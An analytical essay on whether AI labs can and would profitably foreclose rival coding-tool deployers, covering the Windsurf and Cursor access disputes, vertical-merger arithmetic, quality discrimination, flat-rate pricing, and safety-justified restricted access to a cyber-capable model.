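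Some of those customers may have left by choice. Rey and Tirole suggest that AT&T had this risk in mind when it separated from its equipment-making business in 1995. The regional telephone companies bought much of that equipment and were about to become AT&T's competitors. They might have expected AT&T to favour its own network and bought elsewhere, even if AT&T never refused to sell to them.

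## Whether a lab can exclude a rival deployer: the Windsurf and Cursor cases

Foreclosure hurts a company only if it needs the input. Competition authorities therefore ask first whether a supplier can exclude a rival (ability), then whether exclusion would be profitable (incentive) and whether it would harm competition (effect). Ability is probably the easiest to examine in AI, because two labs have publicly moved against code editors that compete with their own products. Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply to Windsurf in June 2025. OpenAI gave notice to Cursor in August 2026, then reversed its decision in December without switching off any model.

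### Essential inputs

Whether a frontier model is an essential input depends on what a deployer would lose by replacing it, including any drop in quality, the engineering time, and the customers who leave during the switch. The best model on the market may therefore be inessential if the second best is nearly as good and easy to adopt. Once a company has built its product around a model, replacing that model can be hard even if it is mediocre.

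A company can do part of the work of switching suppliers in advance by using several at once, which economists call multi-homing. Windsurf and Cursor both did this, and so does Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models side by side and replaces them often. On January 13, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 on February 17, which gave users five weeks to move. But it suggested replacing each with a newer model from the same lab, and moving to a different lab is usually more work.

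Some developers do switch between labs' models quickly. The investor Tunguz reports that in late 2025 xAI's models were processing nearly 6 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a week on OpenRouter, level with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Their popularity then collapsed in early 2026. OpenRouter sells access to many labs' models through one connection, so its customers probably switch more easily than most. Still, the episode suggests that developers can use a model heavily without depending on it.

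### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf makes a code editor that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. In early June 2025, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew almost all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.x models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf was recommending Claude to its own users at the time. It said it had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

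Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the models, but not enough to meet demand. It stopped offering the models directly to people on its free plan and on trials of its paid plan. Those users needed their own API key to use Claude and had to pay Anthropic themselves. Windsurf also temporarily cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and promoted it as an alternative.

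Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the reports about OpenAI were the main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to use it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity it used.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then regained access to Claude, after only about six weeks without full access. The failed takeover disrupted the company so much in that time that its later performance is weak evidence of how much losing Claude harmed it.

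### Cursor, August to December 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion to get a coding product that could compete with Claude Code and Codex, and that the two companies were already training a model together. The purchase closed on August 14. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice under the change-of-owner clause, proposing November 12 as the last day of Cursor's access. That was 76 days away, the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models but get no new ones.

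OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It cited Elon Musk's admission about xAI and said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. It also said that its upcoming model, Astra, made it more accountable for how customers used its technology. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

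Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of the editor's user traffic. Many people online did not believe this, and Truell had a reason to make the loss look small. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how many users would notice the loss. OpenAI's share would be 5 per cent if 5 per cent of users sent it all their requests, but also if half of all users sent it one request in ten, perhaps the hardest one. Ten times as many people would notice the loss in the second case.

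Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that within hours of the notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic was therefore planning to expand its supply to an editor that a competing lab had just bought, a year after it had refused to do so for Windsurf. IDC suspects the difference is SpaceX's computing capacity, which Anthropic wants to use.

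The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on November 12, and had announced no new end date when AlternativeTo published *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build on November 30, naming it after the Grok models it had acquired with xAI. On December 2, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it gives the editor the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and puts stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI said technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible, but did not describe that progress.

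Cursor apparently could not include OpenAI's Astra in its own subscriptions from the model's release in September until the December agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in software engineering.

### What a refused deployer can use instead

The most obvious replacement is another lab's model. When OpenAI gave notice, Cursor already offered Claude, Gemini, Grok and its own model, Composer. It had written the software to run each of them, and its customers were used to choosing between them. Under SpaceX, Cursor has continued to offer models from several labs, and SpaceX's terminal-based coding tool now also supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight ones.

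Open-weight models are the safest substitute in one respect, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a deployer has already downloaded. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models. A deployer could probably accept that lag for background jobs such as summarising a conversation, but a programmer who pays for the strongest available model to fix a difficult bug may not.

The other closed models have a different weakness. Anthropic and Google also sell coding products, so a deployer that loses one integrated lab usually becomes more dependent on another. IDC expected Cursor to become more dependent on Anthropic in this way. As in Ordover, Saloner and Salop's model, the remaining supplier could then raise its price. How much one lab can hurt a rival therefore depends partly on how the other labs respond. Anthropic's offer of more capacity reduced the harm from OpenAI's notice,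 and a second lab's refusal at the same time would have made the harm much worse.

Customers can also arrange their own access to a lab's models. While the cut-off was still planned, OpenAI published a help page listing three ways to keep using its models inside Cursor. Customers could enter their own OpenAI API key, connect through an account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or install the extension for Codex, OpenAI's competitor to Cursor.

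The first two routes cover only Cursor's chat and its coding agent when the agent runs on the programmer's own machine. They don't cover autocomplete, automatic model selection, or the command-line tool. Customers who use a key pay OpenAI for each request on top of their Cursor subscription. IDC concluded that keys would keep the models available but wouldn't replace the managed service that Cursor sells.

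Users' own API keys have also caused practical problems in Cursor. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*, Cursor blocks its own models while a user's OpenAI key is switched on. A reply in *With custom model api key get request error* says GPT-5 models failed because Cursor supported only one of OpenAI's interfaces for users' keys, and the newer models needed a different one. In July 2026, a user reported in *This model does not support custom API* that GPT-5.6 models did not work with a key either.

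But most of these limits come from Cursor's design, and Cursor could presumably remove some of them if it had to rely on keys. A more serious problem is that the lab can block this route too, because it sets the terms that govern both the user's key and the cloud company's right to resell the model. Windsurf's users kept access through keys because Anthropic let them.

### Tooling, new models and notice

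A coding product consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that chooses which files to show it, lets it edit and run code, and checks the results. Different models work best with different instructions and tools, so a deployer that changes labs may have to adjust and retest much of its harness. Cursor had already done this work for several labs, while a company that had built its product around one model would have to start after the lab gave notice that it was cutting off access.

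An integrated lab has a further advantage because it can develop the model and the harness together. IDC expects OpenAI to design future models with Codex in mind, as Anthropic can with Claude Code. If so, a rival with full access to the same model could still get less out of it. The lab would not need to refuse access, and the rival would find it hard to tell whether the lab was disadvantaging it on purpose or had simply built a better product.

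A lab can also seriously harm a deployer by withholding only its next model. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were both about six months old when GitHub retired them. At that pace, a deployer that kept its existing models but got no new ones would soon be selling models its competitors had already dropped. In the Cursor case, withholding new models was the only part of OpenAI's decision that took effect. It began on the day of the notice, so the 76 days did not protect Cursor from it.

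When a company loses access to an existing model, advance notice matters a great deal. The company can change its default model within a day, but finding enough computing capacity elsewhere takes longer. Windsurf could still reach Claude through other hosts, but they could not supply enough capacity. With more notice, it might have been able to reserve some, or at least to warn customers before they signed up.

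### Barnett's case for leaving these markets alone

The law professor Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that competition authorities are worrying about foreclosure in AI before anyone has shown harm. He finds that every layer of the industry has more than one supplier, and that most deals between large technology companies and model developers are non-exclusive.

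His main example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft committed about $13 billion, and OpenAI at first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 the two companies reduced this to a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. They dropped that right in October. By then OpenAI had licensed its chatbot to Apple and was buying computing capacity from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google. It was also reportedly selling its most advanced business products for less than Microsoft charged for competing ones. Microsoft had invested in other model developers, including Mistral and Inflection.

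Barnett reads this as an efficient division of labour. Training a frontier model takes more money than most investors will risk on a young company, so the cloud companies supply the capital and computing while the labs supply the expertise. If Microsoft meant to keep OpenAI's models from competitors, it clearly failed. Blocking such deals to protect competition might leave only the large platforms able to train these models.

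He accepts that foreclosure can harm competition when it forces an equally efficient rival to enter at two levels of the industry to compete at one. In that case, a deployer would have to train its own model because it could not rely on buying one. Cursor was training a model with SpaceX, but it had begun months before OpenAI's notice, so the notice can't have been the cause. Few other deployers could afford to do the same.

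Barnett's evidence on Microsoft and OpenAI is convincing, but it is mostly about companies that supply labs, and his information ends in December 2025. His reasoning applies only partly to rival deployers. Cursor could turn to Anthropic so quickly because its contracts were non-exclusive, but such contracts don't oblige a supplier to keep selling. Windsurf was also free to buy elsewhere and still couldn't get enough supply. Counting suppliers can also overstate a deployer's options. Barnett's table lists 14 developers of general-purpose models, but one is Hugging Face, included for BLOOM, a 2022 model that no coding tool would use to replace Claude.

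The outcome of the Cursor dispute fits his view fairly well. OpenAI and Musk had been fighting in court for a year, yet OpenAI and Musk's company still found terms on which both preferred to trade. But Cursor had the backing of one of the most valuable companies in America when it negotiated, and a competing lab had already promised it more capacity. A small deployer with one supplier would have had much less bargaining power.

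Neither dispute involved a deployer of that kind, and neither produced direct measures of a lab's power, such as how many subscribers left and which product they chose instead. The Windsurf and Cursor cases are good evidence that a single lab can make a rival's product worse for weeks or months. They are weaker evidence that a well-funded rival with several suppliers will survive, since Anthropic's restriction was partial and brief and OpenAI never carried out its main threat. A start-up that depends on one lab's model could be far easier to exclude, and its failure might go unreported.

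## Whether excluding a rival would pay

A lab that can exclude a rival deployer may still prefer to keep collecting that deployer's fees. Competition authorities face the same question whenever a supplier proposes to merge with one of its customers, and they have a rough calculation for it that needs only four numbers. Labs publish almost none of these numbers, so in AI the calculation is mostly useful for identifying which facts would settle the question.

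### The vertical arithmetic

Suppose a rival deployer has 100 customers who all use the lab's model. The lab earns a margin of 10 on each of them, meaning the fee for the model minus the cost of running it. On each customer of its own competing product it earns 40. If the lab cuts the rival off, it loses 10 on all 100 customers, including those who stay with the rival and use another lab's model. It gains 40 on each one who moves to its own product. So the cut-off pays if

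(share of the rival's customers who leave) × (share of those leavers who choose the lab's product) × 40 > 10.

The cut-off therefore pays only if more than 25 per cent of the rival's customers switch to the lab. Economists call the share of departing customers who switch to the lab the diversion rate, and the whole calculation the vertical arithmetic. If 30 per cent of customers leave and half of them switch to the lab, it gains 600 and loses 1,000. If 60 per cent leave and half switch, it gains 1,200 and the cut-off pays. How many leave could easily depend on how good the rival's second-choice model is.

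Pittman (2021), an economist at the US Department of Justice, defines the threshold in *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust and Merger Analysis* as the input margin divided by the sum of the input margin and the downstream margin. The 40 must therefore include the 10 that the lab earns on the model and the 30 it earns on the product built around it. Treating 40 as the product's margin alone would give a threshold of 20 per cent. Pittman also assumes that the rival has no other supplier and loses all its sales. That is too pessimistic for a code editor that offers several labs' models, so the calculation needs a separate term for the share of customers who leave.

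Without better data, an analyst can estimate diversion from market shares by assuming that customers who leave a product move to the remaining ones in proportion to their shares. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites figures from March under which Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the AI coding tool market, together more than 70 per cent. On that basis, about 30 per cent of customers leaving Cursor would go to Claude Code. If Anthropic earned a margin of 10 on each customer it served through Cursor and 40 on each Claude Code customer, over 80 per cent of Cursor's customers would have to leave before cutting Cursor off became profitable.

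The estimate of 30 per cent is probably too low, because people who abandon an editor after it loses Claude are likely to have a strong preference for Claude. Some of them would go to Copilot, which also offers Claude, and Anthropic would keep earning its fee on them. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some companies facing higher Cursor prices moved to Claude Code, while others chose open-source tools. But customers who leave over price may choose differently from those who leave because a model is no longer available.

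A lab with a high margin on its model may still have reason to exclude a rival. It has more to lose, but a high margin also suggests that buyers can't easily replace the input. If the lab's input margin rises from 10 to 20 and the product's own margin stays at 30, the threshold rises from 25 to 40 per cent, but the share of customers who leave after a cut-off probably rises too. Zenger (2020), an economist at the European Commission, says in *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* that merging companies sometimes tell the Commission that a high margin gives them little reason to exclude anyone.

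### A threat that loses money

Regulators have had better data in cable television. In 2010 the cable company Comcast sought control of NBCUniversal, which owned channels that Comcast's competitors also carried. The US communications regulator used earlier disputes in which a distributor had temporarily lost programming to predict how many viewers would leave a competitor that lost NBCUniversal's channels.

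The regulator kept most of its figures confidential, but *Comment on the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission* (Rogerson, 2020) gives approximate ones. If NBCUniversal permanently cut off a competitor, about 5 per cent of the competitor's subscribers would leave, and 13 per cent of those would choose Comcast, which earned about $43 a month on a subscriber. Comcast would therefore gain about 28 cents a month for each of the competitor's subscribers. NBCUniversal was charging the competitor $1.56 per subscriber, so a permanent cut-off would have lost a lot of money.

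Rogerson, who had argued the point to the regulator during the case, nevertheless predicted that the merger would raise the fee by 14 cents, or 9 per cent. Each side's negotiating position depends on what it would earn if the talks failed. After the merger, Comcast would count an extra 28 cents if they failed, so it could hold out for a higher fee. If both sides have equal bargaining power, the fee rises by half of that amount.

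The same reasoning applies to the unprofitable cut-off above, in which 15 of the rival's 100 customers moved to the lab's product. The product earns 30 on each of them beyond the margin on the model, or 4.5 per customer of the rival. With equal bargaining, half of this, 2.25, would be added to the fee. A lab can therefore gain from owning a competing product even if it never refuses to supply anyone and would lose money by refusing.

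Authorities allowed the Comcast deal on the condition that the company not discriminate against its competitors. When the Department of Justice used a similar analysis to challenge AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, the judge was not convinced. Courts want good evidence for the departure and diversion rates, and nobody has published either rate for an AI lab. The weeks when Windsurf lacked full access to Claude would have been a good opportunity to measure them.

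### Reputation, future rivals and scarce computing capacity

The arithmetic covers only the rival's own customers, at today's prices, but other deployers will also notice a cut-off. In the profitable case, where 60 per cent of those customers leave the rival, the lab gains 200. If the lab sells other deployers nine times as much model access as it sold the rival, at the same margin, losing slightly over 2 per cent of that business would cancel the gain.

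Those other deployers have some reason to worry. Brookings notes that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to "build a competing product or service" without its approval, and that in February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work. A legal software company that saw a code editor lose access might well add a second supplier. The risk of losing business this way is probably the strongest restraint on a lab that sells mostly to businesses, although it weakens if the other labs behave the same way.

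Excluding a deployer could increase or reduce future competition between model developers, and a calculation based on this year's margins will leave out both effects. If Cursor loses access and sends its requests to Google, Google earns the fees and has more to spend on its next model. But Fumagalli and Motta's theory would apply if a deployer that prospers with the lab's model could later train its own or become a new developer's first large customer.

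Scarce computing capacity can reverse the result. In the example, the lab loses 1,000 because nobody else buys what the rival was buying. Suppose instead that other customers are waiting for that capacity and will pay the same price, and that a customer uses the same amount of capacity in any product. If 30 per cent of the rival's customers leave it and half of those move to the lab's own product, the lab earns 600 from these 15 customers and sells the other 85 customers' capacity for 850. Its total is 1,450 instead of 1,000, so it gains 450 from the cut-off rather than losing 400.

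Labs do seem to be short of computing capacity. According to Sacra, which researches private companies' finances, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio of its revenue to that expense fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in one quarter, and Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity. Sacra warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, so it can't be used as the 10 in the arithmetic. The shortage may last. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

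A capacity shortage makes it hard to tell why a lab dropped a customer, because even a lab with no product of its own would drop some. Anthropic said in 2025 that it lacked the capacity to serve Windsurf, which was a plausible business reason. But such a shortage would also mean that Anthropic lost little revenue by dropping a competitor.

### Slower service and squeezed prices

A lab can restrict a rival's access without cutting it off entirely. Zenger notes that the vertical arithmetic tests only a complete refusal, although partial foreclosure is typically more profitable because a rival that stays keeps paying the lab.

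Suppose the lab gives the rival somewhat slower service, and 20 of the rival's 100 customers leave. The lab loses 200 in fees but still collects fees on the other 80 customers. If half of those who leave switch to the lab's own product, they bring in 400, so the lab gains 200 overall. Because the lab loses fees only on the customers who leave, it now gains whenever more than a quarter of them switch to its product, however few leave.

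Economists call this quality discrimination, meaning that the supplier gives rivals a slower, less reliable or less capable version of the input than it gives its own product. It differs from tiered access, in which the lab openly reserves its most capable model for chosen customers. The lab's gain disappears if a quarter of the 80 who stay respond by picking another lab's model from the same menu, because the lab then loses a further 200. Users of an editor like Cursor can switch models in seconds, so quality discrimination should be more tempting against a product built around one model.

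Salop and Culley (2015), in *Revising the U.S. Vertical Merger Guidelines*, argue that raising the price of an input is generally more profitable than restricting its supply, because the supplier earns more from every customer who keeps buying. A supplier might restrict supply instead if a regulator controls its prices, or if it has promised one customer terms as good as any other customer's. They add that buyers may find it harder to detect worse quality than a higher price. Labs publish their API prices, so an increase aimed at one rival would probably have to be in a private contract, but a lab could slow that rival's service for an afternoon without explaining why.

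In a price squeeze, the lab can harm a rival without cutting off or degrading its access to the model. Suppose the lab charges 60 a month for the model use that a typical programmer needs, and running a coding tool costs another 15. A rival has to charge 75 to break even. If the lab sells its own equally good tool for 70, an equally efficient rival that matches that price loses 5 a month on every customer. One test is therefore whether the lab's product would still cover its costs if the lab had to pay what rivals pay for the model.

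Squeezes are less attractive than they look because they can reduce the lab's own profit. If the lab spends 40 on running the model, it earns 20 on each of the rival's customers and 15 on each of its own, so every customer it wins from the rival lowers its profit by 5. A lab that squeezes an equally efficient rival must therefore expect some other benefit, such as higher prices once the rival has gone or an advantage over other labs.

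### Flat-rate plans and API prices

Subscriptions for coding tools look like a squeeze. Product Compass' *Claude Code Pricing* lists what Anthropic's flat-rate plans cover: Claude Code, its VS Code extension, and Anthropic's own apps. People who want Claude in Cursor, Windsurf or most other outside tools pay API rates. One such tool, Pi, lets users log in with a Claude subscription but shows a warning, reproduced in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), that Anthropic will bill the use per token. Reece (2026), in *More on Cursor*, observes that OpenAI's $20 plan works in outside products such as Apple's Xcode and the open-source agent OpenClaw, but not in Cursor.

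The gap between the two kinds of price can be very large. An internal analysis by Cursor, reported by Forbes and relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, estimated that a $200 monthly plan could use up to $2,000 of computing. A person who had seen other analyses said the figure was later about $5,000. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) tested the limits of many companies' plans in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* and call the plans highly subsidised. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had estimated in June that a $200 Claude plan could consume $8,000 worth of tokens.

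If that last figure is at API list prices, as it appears to be, then the plan is cheaper than the API for anyone who uses more than one-fortieth of the maximum. A deployer that got half off the list price would still be undercut for anyone who used more than one-twentieth. Cursor could hardly match that for heavy users without losing money on them. Some of its subscribers have noticed. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) quotes a customer on Cursor's $200 plan who said that one small task had used about 21 per cent of the month's quota. (Such complaints prove little alone, and the same page has one from a subscriber to Z.ai, a lab that sells access to its own model.)

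None of this shows that the plans lose money overall. The estimates are for subscribers who use everything the plan allows, and a flat rate normally relies on most subscribers using far less. A token's list price also includes the lab's profit. The $2,000 estimate came from a competitor, and nobody outside the labs knows what large deployers pay. Sound evidence would have to include the average use per subscriber, the cost of serving it, and the discounts in deployers' contracts.

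A good alternative explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly competing with each other. Megalaa and colleagues think that subscriptions, at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, can make sense as a way of winning customers. They report that OpenAI's generous usage limits helped cause a surge in Codex use and repeatedly forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts to its own subscriptions. According to The Decoder, Cursor also subsidises its consumer subscribers, though less heavily.

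A deployer that can't afford to join in is harmed either way. But if a lab loses money on its heaviest subscribers, the 40 in the vertical arithmetic should be negative for those customers, and the lab would earn more this year by leaving them with Cursor.

### Besanson's model of degraded service

*The Inference Bottleneck*, an April 2026 working paper by Besanson, presents a formal model of quality discrimination by AI labs and ranks real companies by the strength of their incentive to discriminate.

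The economic model has one lab, a number of identical rivals that build products on the lab's AI model, and consumers who each choose one product or none. In the first stage, the lab sets the price of access, the quality of service for its own product, and the quality of service for each rival. Quality covers speed, reliability, features, and the amount of text the AI model can take in. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter. In the second stage, the companies that entered decide how much effort to put into their products and what to charge, and consumers choose. A product's overall quality is a weighted average of the lab's service and its maker's effort.

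Besanson's Proposition 1 gives the difference between the quality the lab gives itself and the quality it gives a rival:

gap = { α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] − p × ρ × η ÷ q } ÷ γ

S is the lab's share of the downstream market, s is each rival's share, and q is the quality each rival gets. The table lists the other symbols and the values Besanson uses for Google.

| Symbol | Meaning | Google | If it rises, the gap |
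|---|---|---|---|
| α | Weight of the lab's service in a product's quality | 0.80 | widens |
| m | Lab's margin on its own product | 0.40 | widens |
| p | Price a rival pays for access | 0.15 | narrows |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters | 0.5 | narrows |
| η | How strongly entry responds to service quality | 0.5 | narrows |
| γ | How steeply the cost of better service rises | 1 | narrows |
| N | Number of rivals | 20 | may go either way |

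The first part of the formula is the lab's gain from discriminating. Better service for its own product attracts customers, and worse service for a rival moves some of that rival's customers to the lab. Both effects are larger when customers care more about the service (α) and when each customer is worth more (m). The second part is the access revenue the lab loses when poor service drives rivals away. Besanson uses η for every way a rival can leave, whether it closes down, moves to another lab, or sends part of its traffic elsewhere. The lab discriminates only if the gain is larger than the loss.

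Besanson reports a gap of about 0.27 for Google, with a range of 0.20 to 0.33, the largest of the four companies studied. The formula cannot produce a gap that large. Besanson lists Google's shares of markets such as search and web browsers but assigns no values to S and s. The first part of the formula is largest when Google has half the downstream market and the 20 rivals have 0.025 each. It then equals 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.525, or 0.084, and the second part can only reduce this.

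The gap also has the wrong sign. The equations behind the proposition set the lab's own quality at α × m × S × (1 − S) ÷ γ, which is at most 0.08 here. A rival's quality, q, has to satisfy γ × q = p × ρ × η ÷ q − α × m × S × s. With Google's values, p × ρ × η is 0.0375 and the last term is at most 0.004, so q is about 0.19. The gap, which is the lab's own quality minus the rival's, is then −0.11 at the most favourable market share and lower at any other. On Besanson's numbers, Google would therefore maximise its profit by serving its rivals better than itself. Besanson includes a cost that discourages this outcome, but sets it to zero in the calibration. A positive cost would move the gap towards zero but would not make it positive.

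OpenAI's reported gap of 0.20 fails the same check, since the first part stays below 0.19 even with a single rival. The order of the companies doesn't come from the formula either. Besanson says that the ranking depends mainly on margins and on how widely a company has integrated its products, and that switching costs also vary between companies. But Proposition 1 includes neither integration nor switching costs. It does include α × m, which is 0.375 for OpenAI and 0.32 for Google and would put OpenAI first if their market shares were equal. Besanson warns readers to treat the figures as illustrations, but they still have to follow from the model. The ranking and the estimates of consumer harm that Besanson builds on these gaps are therefore not evidence about Google or OpenAI.

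The mechanism is still useful. It is the same trade-off as in the arithmetic, and it is a sensible guide to where to look: products that depend heavily on the model, labs with high downstream margins, and rivals that would find it hard to leave. Besanson's derivation changes one parameter at a time while holding market shares and the rivals' quality fixed, so even the directions in the table are approximate. In the economic model, each rival also pays a fixed amount for access. Real deployers pay by the token, so a lab starts to lose revenue as soon as a rival's customers use the lab's model less, before any rival leaves.

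In a two-period extension of the arithmetic, a lab might treat everyone equally while deployers build their products around its model, then let the service deteriorate until staying is only just better than switching. A deployer that keeps a second model ready lowers its switching cost, which limits how bad the service can get.

### Testing for degraded service

Besanson also proposes a way to check whether a lab is doing this. A tester sends requests with the same wording, attached data and tools through the lab's own consumer product and its public API at the same time. The tester then compares how long the answers take, how often requests fail, and how much text the model can really use. Besanson suggests recording the time within which half, 95 per cent and 99 per cent of requests finish, rather than only the average, because a rival's customers may mostly notice the worst delays.

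The tester has to repeat this for months, across regions, price plans and volumes of use, and allow for published rate limits, volume discounts and protections against abuse. A gap that appears only at busy times might come from a shortage of capacity, but one that persists for months after allowing for these factors is harder to explain innocently.

Even a careful test will be noisy, because the lab's own product adds hidden instructions, stored results, search and tools that the API may not offer. Some of these are ordinary features the lab is entitled to build, but others, such as tools rivals can't get at all, might be the discrimination itself. Besanson wants testers to decide in advance which differences to remove. For coding tools, that would mean comparing Claude Code with an outside tool configured as similarly as possible.

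Tests of the public API may also miss a slowdown aimed at one customer. A lab that wanted to hurt Cursor could slow down only Cursor's account, and a tester with an ordinary account would see nothing unusual. Cursor would have to run the test itself or let someone else use its connection.

Besanson found no systematic public measurements of this kind as of April 2026, and no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over outside tools. Shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing capacity to newer projects, which it denied doing deliberately. Deliberate degradation, a temporary shortage of capacity and a change in what users asked the model to do would all have produced similar complaints. Outsiders had no matched requests from before and after the reported decline,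 so they could not tell these causes apart.

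## Telling a safety restriction from an exclusionary one

When a lab openly refuses to supply a customer, the refusal is easy to detect, but the reason for it is hard to determine. A model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous to sell to everyone, but it is also valuable to companies that sell security software, which may include the lab itself. Refusing to sell it can both prevent crimes and weaken competitors, and the lab may want both results.

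### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

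Anthropic said it restricted access because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar models. Its "eventual goal" was to let users deploy models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

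Several of the partners compete with Anthropic, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Admitting them from the start suggests that Anthropic wasn't only trying to hold back competitors. But all three also resell Anthropic's models, so including them is weaker evidence of good faith than including OpenAI would have been.

In an essay for the competition-policy site ProMarket, Singh objects that Anthropic's criteria were unclear and that OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and smaller security firms that compete with CrowdStrike were left out. Even a short head start could matter, because Google could use the model to repair its browser before rival browser makers could repair theirs.

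Anthropic gave a clearer criterion on June 2, when it added about 150 organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Oracle and Meta seem to meet that standard. They may even be among the new participants, which Anthropic declined to name (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). There may be a good security reason for keeping the list private, but this means outsiders can't check whether Anthropic left out a competitor.

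### Whether the danger was real

Singh recalls that OpenAI once held back its GPT-2 model because it might be too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms people feared never happened. If Anthropic had exaggerated the danger in the same way, its reason for the restriction would be unfounded.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a software flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of exploit writing and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model itself and also found an improvement over earlier models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos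 Preview's cyber capabilities*). In one of its simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so much of the increase may have come from searching harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that releasing them widely would probably force everyone to patch software much faster.

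Anthropic's reason is therefore fairly convincing, especially for exploits, but it does not obviously justify the whole restriction. By Anthropic's own results, Mythos Preview was also the best coding model anyone had built, and companies that make code editors had to wait for it even if they had no interest in hacking.

Their wait ended on June 9 with the release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. This closed the gap for a company like Cursor after nine weeks, but most of it remained for a security firm because Fable 5's classifiers blocked hacking, among other abilities. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent those two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

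### Besanson's measures and conditions

Besanson's model of degraded service assumes that everyone uses the same AI model. Under tiered access, the lab withholds a better model, so Besanson treats this case separately, using two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the general one, divided by the restricted model's capability. If the restricted model scores 80 on a benchmark and the general one scores 56, the gap is 24 ÷ 80, or 0.30. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model.

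Besanson estimates that Glasswing's tier gap in cybersecurity, comparing Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.7, is 0.25 to 0.40, and that its partner exclusivity is about 0.95. The product of the two is 0.24 to 0.38. Besanson would treat a product above 0.2 as a warning sign if the lab has not been adequately open about the restriction.

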